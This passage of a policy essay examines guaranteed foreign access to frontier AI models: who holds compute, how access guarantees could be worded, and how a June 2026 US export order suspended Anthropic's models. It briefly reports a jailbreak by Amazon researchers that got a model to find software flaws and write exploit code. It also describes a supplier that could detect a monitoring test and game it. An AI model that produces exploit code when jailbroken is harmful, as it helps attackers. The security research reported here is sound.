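# Guaranteed access to frontier AI for other states and the problem of revocability

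## Why other states fear an AI lead, and what access could offer them

Guaranteed access to frontier AI is a proposed bargain in which a country that leads in artificial intelligence promises other countries lasting use of its most capable models, or of the computing power that runs them, so that they have less reason to fear its lead. Suppose the United States made that promise to Brazil, and Brazilian hospitals and tax offices then rebuilt their work around American models. Brazil would have to worry about Washington changing its mind, because the models would run on American machines and whoever supplies that kind of access can usually end it. In June 2026, for example, an American export-control order led the developer Anthropic to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, according to the Brookings think-tank paper *Middle power AI agency*.

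### Frontier models, compute and who holds them

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time, so a promise of frontier access made in 2026 would have to mean a different model in 2028. Training produces a model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections inside the network, which training repeatedly adjusts to improve the model's performance. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

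The alternative is *hosted access*, in which the model runs on the supplier's machines, the weights stay there, and the user sends requests over a network. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 45 of them through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. This was the most common form of release.

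Training a model and running it both take *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training takes a huge amount of compute once, however many people use the model, while running it takes more compute with every added user. A state that promised its models to a whole foreign population would therefore need a lot of compute to serve it.

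Most of that compute is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. An earlier count of AI supercomputers, used by Abecassis and colleagues, gives 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. In Abecassis and colleagues' figures for October 2025, the other six G7 members together had about 7% as much compute as the United States. The two counts use different methods, but in both, all countries other than the United States and China together hold a small share.

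Private ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. All five are American, and some of their data centres are abroad, so a machine on a recipient's own soil may still belong to a company that is subject to US law. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so an American guarantee of compute would also depend partly on Taiwan.

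Models are somewhat less concentrated than compute. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong, though the underlying list is curated by hand by Epoch AI and is not a complete count. The United States and China are also closer in model quality than their compute would suggest. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, though that comparison predates Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Companies working alone made more than 90% of the 2025 models. A government that guarantees access to frontier AI is therefore promising something it does not own, and would need either the consent of a few firms or the legal power to bind them.

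### Fear of an AI lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the extreme case in which the United States, well before anyone else, acquires AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive work. A small head start might compound into a large one. The leader could then perhaps design new kinds of weapons, mount devastating cyber-attacks or run influence operations inside other countries more skilfully than anyone can today. Some writers go further and expect a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Even a nuclear-armed rival might then be unable to protect itself, and would have to wonder whether it would survive as an independent state.

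The danger starts before anyone has such an advantage. A government that expects to lose its power to resist has a reason to act while it still can. Patell and Guest think it might even risk nuclear escalation if it saw the alternative as the end of its sovereignty. The leader can promise to behave well, but it faces a commitment problem, because it would have to keep the promise when it had both the power and a reason to break it. Another, less dramatic danger is that frightened governments develop their own AI recklessly to keep pace.

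Whether any of this could happen is in dispute. Patell and Guest call the underlying capabilities speculative. A nuclear-armed state can retaliate, so the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage to a level it could bear, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates, an analyst they cite, concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. The writers they cite also disagree sharply about how likely a preventive war is.

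But governments act on what they believe, and a defence ministry that has watched the models improve every few months may not believe a technical argument that the advantage is out of reach. That private companies build the models is little comfort either. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts treated a private laboratory's capabilities as an extension of the American state's.

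Uncertainty does help in one way, by making a rival easier to reassure. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up eventually. It then needs only enough reassurance to keep a first strike from looking like the better option until the balance has had time to change.

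### Rivals, allies and states with little AI industry

The states that fear for their survival are mostly rivals. Allies and poorer states have other worries, so the same promise of access would serve a different purpose for each.

For a rival, in practice China, the purpose of access would be to calm fear. Patell and Guest propose restraint, meaning ways for the leader to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. Access would address the same fear by leaving the rival less far behind. Very little of what Washington now offers Beijing resembles this. President Trump announced in December 2025 that American firms could sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and since January 2026 the Commerce Department has been able to license such sales case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up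 to a million chips. The rule covers chips, not frontier models, and licensing one sale does not commit Washington to licensing the next. In 2025 Washington imposed a licence requirement on a different Nvidia chip, the H20, and later reversed that decision. China has also obtained compute without permission. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of its total.

Allies have less reason to expect an attack from the leader. They worry about falling behind it and about facing everyone else without its tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, and it thinks many traditional American allies risk missing the build-out. The podcast host Tom Reed, who interviewed Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht, summarized Leicht's view of the worst outcome for such countries as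 a gradual but irreversible decline while the United States and China race ahead.

The security worry is more immediate. Mythos is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that governments want it for their own defence, and the next advance of that size will probably come from the United States or China, as Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for wider access to Mythos. He argued that Europe needed such tools to protect its energy, water, communications and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

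For the supplier, access is a way to keep allies secure and on its side. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* quotes the official American plan for AI, which says the country must "ensure our allies are building on American technology". An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to do this. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* explains that under the program, the Commerce Department promotes "full-stack" packages, which cover everything from chips and models to finished applications.

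Access has not been steady even for Britain, which is about as close an ally as the United States has. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 11 October the White House had reversed the decision, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The restriction lasted only a few weeks and concerned testing by officials rather than everyday use.

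States with little AI industry of their own want access so that they can share in the gains from AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In June 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on these countries' aims. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, finds that few of them want to build everything themselves. Cheaper, less capable models would be good enough for most purposes, especially if they handle local languages. For a limited set of demanding uses, these states would like assured access to frontier models, plus some domestic capacity in case that access fails. They worry less about catastrophic risks from AI, which weigh heavily in the American debate, than about lost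 jobs and subordination to foreign firms.

Most actual offers go to allies and to states with little AI industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) proposes that American export policy target treaty allies and "critical swing states in the Global South". Companies and charities also make offers. OpenAI has provided nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates, and philanthropic organisations have brokered agreements between American laboratories and poorer countries for particular uses. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it would extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

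An offer of this sort gives a country something to use now. An access guarantee would go further by committing the supplier to provide specified access on terms fixed in advance. The Stanford memo suggests that the United States could trade assured access for safety and security commitments from the recipient, then lists reasons the trade might fail. The first is that many governments do not currently regard the United States as a credible long-term partner.

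### The nuclear comparison and two rival claims

States have faced a similar problem with nuclear fuel, the usual comparison. Nuclear power stations need regular refuelling, and most designs use enriched uranium, which few states can make. A country that buys such a reactor therefore depends on a foreign fuel supplier for decades, much as a country that builds its public services on hosted models depends on a foreign AI supplier.

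Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. *Enrichment* raises that share, nowadays mostly with fast-spinning centrifuges. *Low-enriched uranium* contains less than 20% uranium-235, and most power reactors run on 3 to 5%. Nuclear weapons typically use around 90%, which the same centrifuges can produce, so states that own enrichment plants have generally preferred selling fuel to selling the means of making it. The American programme Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, offered other countries civil nuclear technology on conditions. A recent AI proposal, Chips for Peace, is named after it.

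There are two opposed claims about such arrangements. One is that access reassures other states. A rival with secure use of the leader's models, or something close to them, has a smaller gap to fear. It can use them to repair its software and raise its output, so it loses less by coming second and has less reason to strike early or rush its own programme. An ally with the same access has less reason to turn to a competing supplier. The leader also gives up part of its advantage by sharing, which may be better evidence of its intentions than its public statements.

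The opposing claim is that access creates leverage, meaning concessions a supplier can obtain by threatening a cut-off. The more a recipient builds on foreign models, the greater its dependence, which is the loss it would suffer from a cut-off even after switching to its best alternatives. Abecassis and colleagues expect suppliers to use that position. Suppliers could copy sensitive data that passes through their systems, keep the best capabilities for themselves, demand worse terms of trade, or threaten to degrade or end the service. Axios already describes models and chips as new instruments of American influence over allies. Some American advocates want something close to this reliance. The Foundation for American Innovation wants American technology and standards embedded abroad before credible alternatives emerge, though it also expects broad gains for the countries that buy. Abecassis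 and colleagues argue that refusing access is also risky, because a state that avoids foreign systems may fall economically and militarily behind states that use them.

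## What a guarantee of access has to specify

If the United States promised Brazil only "access to frontier AI", it could keep its word by letting a few officials in Brasília use last year's model. A usable guarantee has to specify what the supplier provides, which models are covered, how soon and how much the recipient can use them, at what price, and who gets priority in a shortage. It also has to specify what the recipient may do with the models, how long the promise lasts, when the supplier may stop, who settles disputes, and whether the promise binds a company or a government.

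### What the supplier hands over

A guarantee of access could cover hosted use of a model, weights that a licensed body runs inside the recipient state, physical chips, or computing time on chips that someone else owns. A government that expects weights but gets only hosted use has a much weaker guarantee than it thought.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies training frontier models together on machines in the United States. He describes two ways to give participating countries access. Users in each country could send their requests to the central project, or the project could transfer the weights under tight security to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve it to local users.

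The central route makes theft and misuse less likely. Local copies answer requests faster and run on the recipient's territory. Belfield compares them to low-enriched uranium that a central plant ships to power stations abroad. Inspectors would have to check that the licensed bodies did not copy the weights or retrain the model for dangerous uses. If a guarantee does not specify the route, the supplier can choose the central one and keep the model on its own machines.

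Chips and computing time are more flexible, since the recipient can use them to train, adapt or run models (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). But they do not come with a frontier model. Brazil could fill a data centre with Nvidia chips and still have nothing to run on them except open-weight models and whatever Brazilian engineers had built. Belfield thinks each generation of chips becomes outdated within years or even months, so a promise of chips would have to include replacements.

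Cloud computing spares the recipient that problem, because the supplier replaces the hardware, but cloud access is easier to take away. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw this access as needed. That flexibility helps a donor with a limited budget, but it is a risk for a ministry that runs its tax system on the service.

### Timing, price and permitted uses

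A guarantee has to specify when access to each new model begins, because otherwise the supplier can keep the recipient permanently one generation behind. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects developers to release future models in stages, first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders (mostly American firms), and then to companies that pass strict identity and security checks. Everyone else might wait months and then get only a chatbot or another finished product, by which time the next model would already be going through the same stages. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 already looked something like this. According to Leicht, foreign governments found only American corporations on the list of partners.

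A supplier might raise its price once the recipient has reorganized its offices around the model. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht treats this as the mildest of three risks, less serious than throttled supply or a cut-off, because a buyer that has kept its software compatible with several models can switch. Even a fair price may be too high for some recipients. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and Dennis and colleagues put the cost of a year's subscription at 20% or more of average yearly income per person in low-income countries.

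Suppliers have good reasons to restrict uses that enable cyber-attacks or *distillation*, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. But a vaguely worded restriction could also block uses the recipient needs. If Brazil's central bank asked a model to look for flaws in its own payment system, the supplier could refuse under a general ban on hacking, even if defence was the main reason Brazil had wanted access.

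### Duration, withdrawal and who is bound

A hospital records system may run for ten years or more, far longer than any model stays near the frontier. A ten-year guarantee therefore has to cover successor models and include a notice period long enough for the recipient to move its work elsewhere.

The grounds for ending access matter even more. An undefined "national security" exception with no outside judge would let the supplier end access whenever it liked. Under rule-bound withdrawal, the supplier could end access only if an outside judge found that conditions stated in advance had been met. Belfield's proposed agreement on chips would work roughly this way. An international agency would check countries against agreed safeguards, and members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met them. A country that failed could regain access by complying.

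Even a fair arbitration panel may rule too slowly. If it took a year to find that a cut-off had broken the agreement, the state would have gone that year without access, and compensation could not undo that. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to maintain access until the panel rules.

A recipient also needs commitments from both the developer and its government, and an ordinary customer has neither. A government can forbid a company to fulfil a supply contract, so a contract with Anthropic would not have kept its models running in June 2026. A government's promise not to interfere is not enough either, because the government does not own the models. Leicht notes that buyers usually cannot enforce the conditions of access in developers' standard terms, and that these young companies keep changing their prices and their range of models. He proposes that governments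 negotiate long-term framework agreements with the developers, covering both ministries and private firms.

### Fixed quantity, fixed share or parity

The quantity of access is hard to specify because what is being measured changes quickly. A supplier could promise a fixed amount of access to a named model, a fixed share of its capacity, or *parity*, meaning the same treatment its domestic customers get.

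| Promise made in 2026 | What the recipient has in 2028 | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Service from a named model, costing $1 billion a year in 2026 | The same service, now costing about $6 million a year | Any newer model |
| 2% of the supplier's capacity | More computing power, if the supplier has grown | A right to run the newest models on it |
| Parity with domestic customers | Each new model on the day domestic customers get it | A minimum quantity, and models that no customer can use |

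The first row rests on Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $1 billion worth of service would cost about $77 million after one year and about $5.9 million after two. Brazil would still receive everything the promise named, and the model would be as useful in a hospital as before. But Brazil could buy the same capability on the open market for less than 1% of the original price, so the guarantee would add almost nothing. Companies in the supplier's country would meanwhile have moved on to much better models.

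The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects other estimates, including one that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold a year on another, AIME 2024. At the slower rate, the service would still cost about $96 million after two years, so the promise would keep roughly a tenth of its value. A named model would also remain useful as a fallback, since even an old model could keep basic services going if the supplier cut a country off from everything newer.

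A guarantee of a fixed share of a supplier's compute grows as the supplier does. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Two per cent of that spending would have been about $9 million in 2023 and would be about $800 million a year now. The parties would have to agree on which computers count towards the total. If only the machines that serve customers count, the supplier can reduce the amount it must provide by moving chips to training.

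Parity holds its value best because it follows the frontier, however cheap older models become. Trade law has a similar rule, national treatment, under which a country treats imported goods no worse than its own. But what parity guarantees depends on whose access is used for comparison. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, most American businesses could not use it either, so parity with an ordinary American customer would have given Brazil nothing. Parity with customers would also give nothing if a developer kept its best model for its own research. Parity also permits a suspension that applies to everyone, so Anthropic's suspension of its models for all users in June 2026 would not have broken a parity clause.

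Parity also doesn't cover the American government's early access. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose partners for early access.

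President Trump's order says its review provisions cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could delay new capabilities for companies that depend on frontier models. A foreign government with parity would face the same delay. A month would hardly matter to a tax office, but it could matter a great deal to a team defending a power grid, because American intelligence agencies, Leicht suspects, would like to see which software flaws a new model can find and use them before everyone else has fixed them.

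### Guarantees compete with domestic demand

Leicht argues that frontier AI differs from ordinary software, which costs its maker almost nothing to copy. Each additional request takes computing power that the developer could have used for someone else, and the leading developers have repeatedly run short and cut back what they offer. He describes Anthropic as so short of compute that it sought spare data-centre capacity, including at its rival xAI. Giving one country access to the newest models therefore leaves less capacity for others.

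Falling costs do not solve this, because they make last year's capability cheap while the best model available at any moment has, according to Leicht, been getting more expensive to run. Waiting for the price to drop works for a country that needs only adequate AI, but not for one whose banks face attackers with the newest models.

Leicht suspects that the United States would serve its own firms first. He points to the GAIN Act, an earlier American proposal whose supporters considered giving American buyers the right of first refusal on American chips, and thinks the same logic could spread to the use of models. The United States set a precedent with nuclear fuel in 1974, when it ran short of uranium enrichment capacity and stopped taking new orders.

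The wording of a priority clause can make a large difference to foreign customers when capacity is short. Suppose customers want 100 units of a model's time, 75 of them at home and 25 abroad, and the supplier can provide only 80. If it cuts everyone in proportion, foreign customers get 20 units. If it serves domestic customers first, they get 5. Compliance would also be difficult to check. Leicht compares AI suppliers to oil exporters, which can always claim a technical constraint that the contract does not cover. A recipient also cannot build up a reserve of hosted access as it can with oil.

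It is less clear how long the scarcity will last. Epoch AI said in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, but Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing about fourfold a year. Leicht's argument is most convincing over the next year or two, while the stock of chips is roughly fixed. Over the longer term, a firm commitment to foreign customers could help pay for new capacity, and Leicht himself suggests that allies host American data centres in return for guaranteed access.

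### Proposals for sharing access

The best-known proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), makes access part of a bargain about safety. It suggests that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states that make three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, applying common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members. They would also practise *non-proliferation*, using measures such as export controls and security rules to keep non-members from acquiring high-risk models.

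The three commitments support one another. Sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation, and non-proliferation stops outsiders from undercutting them. An international organisation would publish the standards, national governments would put them into law, and outside experts and fellow members would check compliance.

Recipient states would help design the benefits and could choose among forms such as subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, and cash. O'Keefe does not specify the amounts and admits that nobody yet knows what an attractive and fair scheme would look like.

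O'Keefe is clearer about how access might end. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software. The organisers would also have to prevent a member from leaving the agreement and keeping shared chips and weights. That favours hosted access, which a supplier can withdraw at once. Hosted access therefore makes the rules enforceable but leaves recipients exposed, and their safety depends heavily on who decides that a state has broken the rules. O'Keefe does not settle who would decide, though he thinks members may want procedures to restrain the more powerful states from acting unilaterally when members coordinate export controls.

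Belfield's joint project ranks its members more explicitly. He expects the American government to make the main decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which grouped partner countries into tiers by contribution and used the tiers to set the order in which they received aircraft. Such a scheme would settle in advance who waits in a shortage, though a poor country would probably wait longest.

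Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe a menu of options and do not commit to one bargain. A supplier state could share the inputs to AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns:

- **Inputs** include compute, data, technical skills and knowledge of training methods. Several states could fund a common pool of compute, much as European countries share the particle accelerators at CERN, or donors could subsidise chips and cloud services for developers in poorer countries.
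- **Access** could become cheaper through public subsidies, lower prices in poor countries, open models, or research that makes models less costly to run.
- **Money** could take the form of cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

These options protect a recipient in different ways. Cash lets it buy from any supplier, but doesn't help if all of them refuse to sell or have run out of capacity. Shared compute is of little use without engineers. Subsidised access would miss many of the poorest people, since about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet. Subsidies have also been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised less than $8 million to help countries buy American AI technology.

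### What suppliers offer in late 2026

The American AI Exports Program is now the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The Commerce Department selected 33 consortia for it in mid-November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Each consortium offers a full-stack package, which American commercial diplomats will present to foreign buyers. The consortia also get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The department planned to start a second phase on 30 November for companies that want to pursue a single deal without offering the full package.

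The programme's benefits go to the sellers, and even those are not guaranteed. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) states that selection does not guarantee an export licence, financing or that any foreign buyer will choose the package. It lists no promise of continued supply to the buyer. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) likewise explains that selection brings government support and is not an export contract. A consortium could still commit to continued supply in its own contract with, say, Brazil's health ministry, but the US government could still refuse a licence.

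One clause could give recipients a little more control. In exceptional cases, it lets a foreign firm provide the models or the largest part of the hardware, but only for the firm's home country and only after the Commerce Department decides that this serves the American national interest.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration in June to use the programme as economic statecraft, not merely to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If it only approves such deals, a foreign buyer will get roughly what the market already offered.

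Pax Silica, an American-led consortium of countries for cooperation on AI, is mostly about things other than access to models. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States announced new initiatives to expand the consortium in June 2026. In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade would help a country building data centres, but a commitment to speed does not specify how much material the country can get, or for how long.

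Agreements between companies and governments come closer to actually supplying access. OpenAI has made several under its Stargate initiative, but Leicht considers most limited in scope and not designed to serve a whole economy. He thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to what a recipient needs, but much of it has stalled.

China mainly offers capable open models. Its developers publish the weights, so a supplier cannot remotely switch off a copy already on Brazilian machines. Brazil can use that model freely for as long as it has the hardware to run it. But Leicht estimates that open models are usually a generation behind the frontier. Publishing one also does not oblige a developer to publish the next, and Leicht doubts that other countries can rely on China to keep publishing them once they depend on its models.

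## How access can be withdrawn, and the cut-off of June 2026

*Revocability* is how easily a supplier can end or reduce access after granting it. This matters to recipients because almost any access can end eventually. If an American company can disable a model in Brazil tonight, Brazil's access is highly revocable. The access is much less revocable if the company must give two years' notice and Brazil holds its own copy, though the company could still refuse to supply the next model.

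### What makes access easy to revoke

The developer, the cloud company that hosts its model and the government that regulates both companies might each be able to cut Brazil off without the others' agreement. Brazil would be safer if two of them had to agree, or if a court could rule before a cut-off took effect.

A supplier can disable a hosted model in minutes, so the amount of notice it must give matters a lot. A hospital with six months' notice can move its records system to another model and test the replacement, while a hospital with no notice has to start by finding out which of its services have stopped.

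It also matters how narrowly the supplier can cut off access. A company that can only shut off every customer at once would lose its own revenue and anger people at home, but one that can shut off a single ministry or city loses very little by doing so. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, JPMorgan Chase has cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, as Goldman Sachs did before it, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use. The banks' employees elsewhere could presumably keep using the models.

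A recipient government may not notice that its access has been reduced. It would notice a cut connection, but it might miss a slight decline in the model's quality, and then it couldn't protest.

Finally, *residual use* is what a recipient can still do, and for how long, after the supplier withdraws access. A country with two years of residual use has time to negotiate or find another supplier, even if the cut-off came without warning.

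### Open and quiet ways to withdraw access

The most open way to withdraw access is a stop order, in which a government or developer declares that the service is over. Because the order is public, the recipient can complain and perhaps go to court.

Non-renewal attracts less attention. When a contract ends, the supplier can decline to sign another or ask a price the recipient cannot pay. The supplier has broken no promise, so the recipient has no grounds to sue.

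A supplier can also withhold its next model while leaving existing access in place. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason. Britain kept its existing access, but its testers no longer saw the newest model before launch.

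With rationing, the recipient keeps the model but gets less use of it. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it told most subscribers that they could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model for the first week and would have to buy credits after that (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Those limits applied in every country, but a supplier could apply similar ones only to foreigners and blame a shortage of chips.

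A silent drop in quality is the hardest form of withdrawal to prove. The supplier could send foreign requests to a cheaper model, use less computing time on each answer, or widen the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic openly widened such a filter in July. The new filter stops more harmless coding requests than the old one, passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Without the notice, the user would see only a weaker answer.

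A recipient could watch for this by giving the model the same kind of test every week. If the model normally gets 80% of the questions right, chance alone typically moves its score on a 100-question test by about four points either way, so a real drop of five points would be easy to miss. On 2,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by less than one point, and the drop would stand out. Even then, the supplier might recognise the test and answer it with the better model.

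### What still works after a cut-off

| What the supplier provided | What still works when supply stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | Nothing | No time at all |
| Weights held in the recipient country | The same model | As long as the recipient has chips to run it, though newer models overtake it |
| Chips in the recipient country | Any model whose weights the recipient holds | Several years, until the chips wear out |
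| Fuel for a nuclear reactor | The reactor | Until the loaded fuel is spent, usually within two years |

When hosted access ends, users can no longer run the model, but they may keep the results of earlier use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can find flaws in their own software. Its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). If a bank fixes a flaw and then loses access to the model, the flaw stays fixed. A tax office that uses a hosted model to answer letters gets no such lasting benefit.

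Weights do not wear out, so a copy will work as well in 2030 as it did in 2026. But its training data will include nothing about laws passed since then, and other people will have better models. An old copy could stay useful for many years for sorting hospital records, but might be of little use after a year for defending a bank against attackers with the newest models. The copy also needs hardware. If Brazil ran it in an American company's data centre, the company could turn off the machines, and Brazil would be unable to run its copy.

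Large cloud companies generally depreciate their servers over about five or six years, which gives a rough idea of how long chips remain worth running. Chips also fail a few at a time, so the recipient's capacity would shrink slowly. But a chip built to stop working unless its maker keeps renewing a licence would be almost as easy to revoke as a hosted model.

Most power reactors need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and a supplier's refusal to sell fuel has no effect on the reactor until then. If the refusal came at a random point in an 18-month cycle, the operator would have nine months on average to find another supplier, and longer if it had fresh fuel in store. A user of hosted AI might have only hours to find one.

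### The order of 12 June 2026

Institutions outside the United States had only just begun to get Anthropic's strongest models when the cut-off came. Anthropic had announced on 2 June that it was expanding Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic also offered access to the European Union in early June, after weeks of negotiation.

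On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks, and a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to reports collected in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*.

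The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time the next day, a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties, the same article reports. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

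Although the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, the company disabled both models for everyone that evening because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that all the company's other models would stay available.

Some organisations also kept Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic had been sharing since April. The security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access. The Next Web sees a pattern of American firms keeping access while a European agency was left out. Three named organisations are weak evidence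 of a pattern, but Anthropic did not say how it chose who got access.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

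The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation allows the department to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, gives that risk as Lutnick's reason for acting. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and a rule about countries such as China and Russia is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Britain and Japan.

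It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. If someone in Brazil sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights never leave Virginia. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that a bill before Congress would give the department the power to control such use.

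The department could reply that a rival might copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States do not cover the version of a program a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

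Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. If a court agreed, the department would need a new law to stop foreign use of hosted models in this way. Until then, a government buying access has to assume that a similar letter could arrive at any time.

### The security argument and the objections to it

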